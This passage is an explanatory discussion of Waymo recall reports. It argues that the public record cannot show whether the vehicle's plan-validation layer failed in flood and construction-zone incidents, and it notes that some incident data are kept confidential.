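None of the three recall reports mentions the validation layer. The cause field is blank in all three, although two explain the fault elsewhere. In the flood, the layer might have had no rule for deep water, or it might have classified the lower speed as safe. It might even have rejected a faster plan and used the slower drive into the water as its fallback. In the construction zones, the layer might have had no information that the lanes were closed, or it might have had that information and still accepted the plan. These possibilities would require different repairs, and nothing in the public record makes one more likely than the others.

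To determine the layer's role in an incident, investigators would need the plan the network proposed, the scene description the layer received, the result of each test and the plan the car followed. To judge the layer's overall value, they would also need to know how often it intervened and how many of those interventions prevented a collision. The public recall reports contain none of this information.

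Even the number of failures is sometimes confidential. NHTSA marked the total number of school-bus incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the agency's filing. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its stops during the power cut but still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.
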